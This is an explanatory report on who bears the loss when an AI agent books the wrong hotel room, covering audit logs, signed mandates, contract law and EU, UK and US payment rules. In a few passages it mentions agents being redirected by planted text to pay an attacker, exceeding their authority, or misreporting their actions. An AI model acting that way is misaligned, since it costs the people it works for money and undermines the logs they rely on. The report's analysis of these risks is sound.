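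### What the records have to show

An audit trail is a record that shows afterwards who authorised an action and who carried it out. For the €338 booking, a useful one might look like this:

| Time | Event | Who has a record of it |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | The employee types "refundable, two nights, at most €400" | The company |
| 09:05 | The employee signs a mandate for either of two rooms, at most €400 | The company, and later the site and the wallet |
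| 11:40 | The agent reads the room's page | The company, if it saves a copy |
| 11:41 | The site signs an offer marked "non-refundable" | The site and the company |
| 11:42 | The wallet approves 33,800 euro cents | The wallet |
| 11:42 | The site confirms the booking | The site and the company |

The word "refundable" is in the 09:02 entry but not in the mandate, so the condition was lost before the agent opened the page. A log that began at 09:05 would show no error. The saved page would preserve any planted text, which the hotel's owner could delete from the site the next day. The company should also record the agent and model versions, since an update can change how an agent chooses.

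Software outside the language model should write these entries, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. The other side in a dispute may also suspect the company of editing its log. To guard against this, the company can include in each entry a hash of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. If it also sends the latest hash to an outsider each day, it can't change older entries without being detected. These measures don't show that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it.

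NIST's concept paper treats much of this as unsolved. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log "their actions and intent" so that others can verify the record, and how to tie each action to a person's authorization. They also want to track where an agent's prompts and data came from. Actions are much easier to log than intent. The reasons a model gives are text it generated, so an investigator should treat them as clues.

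No single party holds the whole trail, and some arrangements leave much better evidence than others:

| Arrangement | Deployer's records | Service's records | Payment provider's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Whatever the agent's software logs | Actions by the employee's account, with no sign of the agent | An ordinary charge |
| OAuth token that names agent and user | The grant and each request | The agent, the user, the scope and each action | An ordinary charge |
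| Company rules at a gateway | The rule, the request and the decision | Only the requests that got through | An ordinary charge |
| AP2 mandates | Both mandates and the receipts | The Checkout Mandate and the signed offer | The Payment Mandate and its limits |
| x402 payment | The request and the signed payment | The request and a wallet address | The transfer, and sometimes a description of the purchase |
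| Approval in the agent's own window | The prompt and the answer | Nothing about the approval | Nothing about the approval |

When an employee clicks "approve" in the agent's window, only the company or the agent's maker holds evidence of the approval, and either may have an interest in the outcome of a dispute. If the employee approves on the site's own page, or signs the approval on their phone, there is a record that someone else can check.

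The company should also keep its logs long enough to use them. In the EU, a consumer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and a traveller may not discover a bad booking until the stay begins. A 30-day retention period would often be too short.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a mandate proves that somebody with a particular key signed that exact text and that nobody has changed it since. If the key is on the employee's phone behind a fingerprint check, the signature is strong evidence that the employee approved the text. It isn't conclusive, because faulty software might have displayed one text and signed another.

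The signature can't show that the agent understood the employee. Suppose the employee signs the sentence "Book a refundable double near the client's office", meaning the office where the meeting is, but the agent books a hotel beside the client's other office in the city. The signature is still valid because it covers only the words. If the mandate lists room codes instead, the signature is valid even if the agent chose the wrong codes.

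A signed limit can also count against the person who signed it. The company can use the €400 mandate to show that a €600 charge went beyond its permission, but the booking site can also use it to show that the €338 booking met every condition. The employee's original message still proves what they told the agent, but the site never saw that message.

### Contracts that no person read

In the United States, the company almost certainly could not escape its contract with the hotel by arguing that no human at the company agreed to a non-refundable rate. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, that state's version of the main rule, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or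 reviewed" what they did. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, which covers an AI agent.

The Act does let people undo some mistakes. The version enacted by the Massachusetts Legislature provides two routes:

- **An agreed check.** Suppose both parties agreed to use a procedure that detects errors, and only one of them used it. The party that used it can escape an error that the other would have caught by doing the same.
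- **A slip by an individual.** A person who makes an error while dealing with the other side's software can undo it if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the error promptly, return anything received and not have benefited.

The rule about slips doesn't help with the €338 room, because the buyer's own software made the error. It would help someone who typed 22 nights instead of 2 into a site with no confirmation page. The agreed check is more promising, since the company and the site could arrange for the site to send back the dates, price and cancellation terms and wait for the company's software to confirm them. Without such an agreement, the ordinary law of mistake applies, and it rarely helps a buyer whose mistake the seller had no reason to notice.

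UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). It is a template, with no legal force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on who an automated system's actions are attributed to. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the hotel example, the company did all three.

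Article 8, which countries may leave out, provides an exception. The booking site could not rely on the agent's order if both of these were true:

1. The company could not reasonably have expected the agent to place it.
2. The site knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

An order for 200 rooms for one guest would probably qualify. The €338 booking would not, because the site routinely sells non-refundable rooms and had no reason to suspect a mistake. But if the order had included a machine-readable condition that the room must be refundable, the site could hardly claim that it didn't know. A permission that the service can see, such as a delegation credential or a grant like PACT's, may therefore help the company in court as well as during the purchase. A rule stored only in the company's own gateway gives no such help, because the service can't see it.

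Article 7 determines who is bound to the hotel, but not who finally pays. The company could still claim against the agent's maker under other law, since the Model Law doesn't govern that claim.

Businesses that deal with each other regularly can settle these points by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a European Law Institute project to draft standard terms for this purpose, which the Institute has not yet approved. Such terms would suit the company and its usual booking site, but would not help with a small hotel that the agent has just found.

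### Unauthorised payments in the United States

A contract can bind the buyer even when the buyer's bank has to refund the payment, because payment law asks only whether the payer authorised it. Two US regulations protect consumers, so suppose for the moment that the employee pays from a personal account. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, explains how they work:

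| | Regulation E | Regulation Z |
|---|---|---|
| Payments covered | Debit cards and electronic bank transfers | Credit cards |
| Most a consumer can lose to unauthorised payments | $50 if reported within two business days, $500 within 60 days, and no cap on later losses | $50 |
| Who has to prove that the payment was authorised | The bank | The card issuer |
| Whose payments count as authorised | Anyone with actual authority, and anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or credentials | Anyone with actual, implied or apparent authority |

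The employee would lose at most $50 if a thief stole their debit card number and charged $385, as long as they reported it promptly, but could lose the full $385 if they gave the number to an agent that spent the money on the wrong room.

Sources disagree on how firmly the law requires this result. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the US law firm Goodwin, calls the question between user and bank "largely settled". Users who hand over credentials are responsible for what follows, unless the bank knew they had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association is less sure, and asks whether authorising an AI agent counts as handing over a card. Regulation E refers to giving the card to a "person", which an AI agent is not. That may not help the consumer, because if the agent is only a tool, as the judges in the Perplexity case saw it,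 the bank can argue that the consumer used it to make the payment.

Goodwin is probably right about ordinary mistakes. Attacks are harder to judge. A payment is unauthorised if a criminal obtained the consumer's credentials by fraud or robbery, but nobody has tested whether this rule covers planted text that makes an agent pay the attacker without revealing the card number.

Regulation E also requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly cover the cost of agents' mistakes. A $3,850 charge for a $385 room is clearly incorrect, but the right charge for the wrong room probably isn't, because the bank transferred the amount the order specified.

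For credit cards, the important term is "apparent authority", which exists when the cardholder's conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone may act for them. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This would help an employee who arrived to find no room, but not one who got the non-refundable room exactly as offered.

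A company has fewer rights than a consumer. Regulation E protects only consumers' accounts. Regulation Z's $50 liability cap also covers business cards, but a company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to give it up. The company therefore depends mainly on its contract with the issuer and on the card network's rules. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the major networks have gone beyond the law by removing cardholders' liability for unauthorised transactions and adding rights to reverse charges. The association warns that an agent looking for lower fees might choose a payment method without these protections, such as a stablecoin.

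### Europe's link between approval, amount and payee

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires strong authentication for most online payments. As Taylor Wessing's *Agentic AI in payments* (2026) explains, the payer must supply two of three things: something they know (a PIN), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). For online payments there is a further requirement, called dynamic linking. Article 5 of the EU's technical standards (Delegated Regulation 2018/389) has four parts:

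1. The payer sees the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication produces a code that is specific to both.
3. The code that the bank accepts matches the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to either makes the code invalid.

This suits request-time permission very well. The employee sees "€372 to the booking site" and approves the payment with a fingerprint. If the site then tries to charge €390, the code fails.

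The instruction "Spend up to €400 at any suitable hotel" specifies neither an exact amount nor a payee. Ganado Advocates' *EBA Q&A clarifies strong customer authentication requirements in open banking solutions* reports the European Banking Authority's (EBA) clarification that a bank may reuse a PIN from earlier in the session but must ask for a new possession or fingerprint check at the time of payment, which an employee on a plane can't provide. A question submitted to the EBA contains a similar objection, that long-lived tokens let software start new payments without a new authentication.

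An AP2 mandate may not solve the problem, because the authentication has to come from the payer, but the agent signs the final amount and payee with its own key.

Consent is more flexible than authentication. The directive lets a payer consent to a series of payments, and Taylor Wessing considers that a contract with a payment provider could generally allow this for an agent. The company could therefore give valid consent in advance and still have no strong authentication for a particular payment. Several arrangements might close the gap:

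- **A blocked amount.** With a card, the employee can authenticate a hold of exactly €400 at the booking site, which then charges €372. The employee has to know the site beforehand.
- **A charge started by the seller.** The employee authenticates once to set up a mandate, and the seller starts later payments. Grabowski and Costea (2026), in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence*, conclude that agents' payments are not equivalent to these, because here the payer's side starts the payment.
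- **A trusted payee.** The employee authenticates once to add the booking site to a list at the bank, which may then skip the check for payments to that site.
- **A corporate payment process.** The rules exempt secure payment systems that only businesses can use, if the national regulator is satisfied with their security. This is the company's best option, but consumers can't use it.

Payments of up to €30 are also exempt, within limits on their number or total value, which could cover cheap purchases of data by card. None of these arrangements clearly allows a consumer's agent to pay €370 to a hotel that the consumer had not heard of before that day.

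### Three bookings that go wrong

Suppose the company uses an agent that another business supplies. The employee either signs the limits before boarding a flight (advance permission) or approves the final booking on a phone (request-time permission). No court has decided a case like these, so the table gives the most likely result.

| What went wrong | Who probably pays with advance permission | Who probably pays with request-time permission | What is unsettled |
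|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates, €372 | The company | The company if the screen showed the wrong dates, otherwise whoever caused the mismatch | Whether a maker owes compensation when its model misreads a request |
| Non-refundable room, €338 | The company, unless the order told the site that the room had to be refundable | The company, if the screen showed the cancellation terms | How far a site must heed conditions that arrive with an order |
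| Fraudulent seller, €370 | The seller's bank if the company paid by card, otherwise usually the company | The same | Whether rules for people tricked into paying cover a tricked agent |

**The agent books the wrong dates.** The employee asks for 17 to 19 March, but the agent books 10 to 12 March. If someone reads the confirmation in time, the company cancels and loses nothing, so the refund condition also protects against booking mistakes. If nobody notices until the employee arrives on the 17th, the company loses the €372. The bank has no reason to return it, because the amount and the payee were both within the permission.

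The company could try to recover the money from the agent's maker. Its claim is stronger if the agent was acting on advance permission, since nobody at the company had a chance to catch the error. If the employee approved a screen that plainly showed 10 to 12 March, the maker will point to that approval. If the screen showed 17 to 19 March but the order had different dates, the employee never approved the actual booking, and the logs should show whether the agent's software or the site changed the dates.

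**A non-refundable room.** EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but that right excludes hotel stays on fixed dates, and the company isn't a consumer anyway. The result therefore depends on whether the site knew about the refund condition. If the employee stated it only in the chat with the agent, the site did nothing wrong. If the site accepted a mandate with a "refundable until" constraint and then sold a non-refundable rate, the company has a good argument for getting its €338 back.

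Asking an employee to approve an agent's booking makes a wrong booking less likely, but it makes the money harder to recover if one happens. Courts generally hold people to terms they accepted, whether or not they read them. An employee approving the fiftieth prompt of the day is unlikely to catch a mistake, but the seller and the agent's maker can still use the approval as evidence against the company.

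Suppose an employee's agent books a room for €370 from a fake hotel, which then disappears. If the company paid by card, it tells its card issuer that nobody provided the room, and the issuer reclaims the money from the seller's bank. That bank normally recovers the money from the seller, but bears the loss if the seller has vanished. It makes little difference when the employee gave permission, because the company's complaint is that there was no room.

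The chance of recovering money depends heavily on the payment method. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund many victims of bank-transfer fraud, up to £85,000, but only consumers, charities and very small businesses qualify. The rules are written for cases where somebody deceived a person. Stablecoin payments have no such refund process. A list of allowed payees would prevent the loss by blocking payments to anyone else.

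### Guidance from regulators and standards bodies

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says that a business using an AI agent to deal with customers is responsible for what the agent does, as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) advises businesses to test their agents, have a person check their decisions regularly and fix problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

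This would apply to the booking site if its own agent misdescribed the cancellation terms. In one of the guidance's examples, a service whose agent finds deals for consumers must return accurate results and disclose how much of the market it searched. The guidance is much less useful to a company whose agent buys the wrong room from another business, because consumer law doesn't cover most of that transaction.

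UK officials have so far mostly asked questions about payments made by agents. In its July 2026 consultation, *Modernising payment services regulation*, HM Treasury asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority named agentic payments as a live policy question in March, without changing any rules. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says the core issue is when an agent's payment exceeds the payer's authority, whether because the agent hallucinated or because it pursued its goal too aggressively. According to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments*, the government has already committed to revoking the statutory requirements for strong authentication so that the Financial Conduct Authority can write rules based on outcomes. Those rules could leave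 more room for spending limits set in advance.

The EU has agreed on the text of a new Payment Services Regulation, which Dudkowiak, a Polish law firm, expects to apply in 2028. Freshfields notes that the regulation will make technical providers directly liable, within limits, if their failure causes a financial loss. These providers include companies that deliver strong authentication for a bank, so the rule might cover the operator of an AP2 approval screen.

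The EU's AI Act does little to regulate purchases by AI agents. Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells tools for payment disputes, notes that shopping agents are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Grabowski and Costea argue that agentic payments should be on the list because existing law only partly addresses their risks.

Chargeflow found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as of November 2026. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes Representative Bill Foster, who worried at a hearing in June about the lack of legal certainty when an agent makes a payment go "off the rails".

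NIST's project could eventually help with evidence, though it has no authority over who pays. Booth and colleagues plan a practice guide with a working example built from commercial products, and they want it to link each action to the agent that took it and the person who authorised it. The NCCoE has since opened an online resource hub for the project, but a company that needs an audit trail this year will have to design its own.

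### Arguments over who should pay

The company that deploys an agent chooses it, sets its limits and benefits from its work. The company can also require approval for purchases where a mistake would be expensive, and holding it responsible gives it a reason to do so. With the company responsible, a hotel that knows nothing about the agent has someone to hold to the contract. But the company can't inspect or retrain the model. A large employer may be able to negotiate compensation from the model's maker, while a three-person firm has to accept the standard terms.

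Only an agent's maker can fix a fault that affects every customer. If an agent drops the refund condition for 10,000 users and each loses €338, they lose €3.38 million in total, but few would go to court over €338. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue such claims, partly because the terms of most online tools require arbitration and restrict group lawsuits. A maker that had to pay for these losses would have a strong reason to prevent them.

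However, a maker can't know that "near the client" meant the other office. If it had to pay for every disappointing purchase, it would probably make the agent ask about everything or charge more to cover the risk. Holding the maker responsible is easier to justify when the agent ignored an explicit instruction, misreported what it was buying or followed planted text that a well-built agent would have resisted. A maker that takes undisclosed commission from sellers should also answer for the result, since people who act for others normally have to disclose such conflicts.

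**Services.** The booking site writes the offer and controls the checkout, so it can label the cancellation terms clearly, detect duplicate orders and check any conditions that come with an order. If it ignores a condition it accepted, it should pay. But it usually doesn't know what the employee wanted, and if it also had to pay for agents' own mistakes, it would have a strong reason to block them.

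The case for holding users responsible is that they know best what they want, and may give careless instructions if somebody else always bears the losses. But users who had to bear the loss from every mistake by an agent might sensibly refuse to let one pay. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the limits on consumers' losses, which Congress introduced in 1978, with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments.

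Customers will ask their banks for refunds whoever was at fault. Freshfields (2026) points out that payment providers must decide how to verify an agent and whether they can ensure that its payments match the payer's instructions. A bank that receives only a card number and an amount can't do either. It would be fairer to hold a wallet responsible for an AP2 limit, since the wallet receives the limit and agrees to check it.

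The most workable rule would make whoever controlled the failed check bear the loss. The wallet provider would pay for a charge above the signed limit, the site for breaking a condition it accepted, the agent's maker for an instruction its software dropped, and the company for a limit it never set. Users would pay only for mistakes in their own instructions or for approving a clear and accurate prompt. This rule requires logs that the parties trust, and it is hard to apply when several checks fail at once.

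Legislators are unlikely to write such a rule soon, at least in the United States. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests private network rules instead, which would bind developers, sellers and banks much as card networks' rules bind their members. Card networks already use their rules to decide most disputes without a lawsuit. But they wrote those rules for banks and sellers, and an agent developer that never handles the money may have no reason to agree to them.
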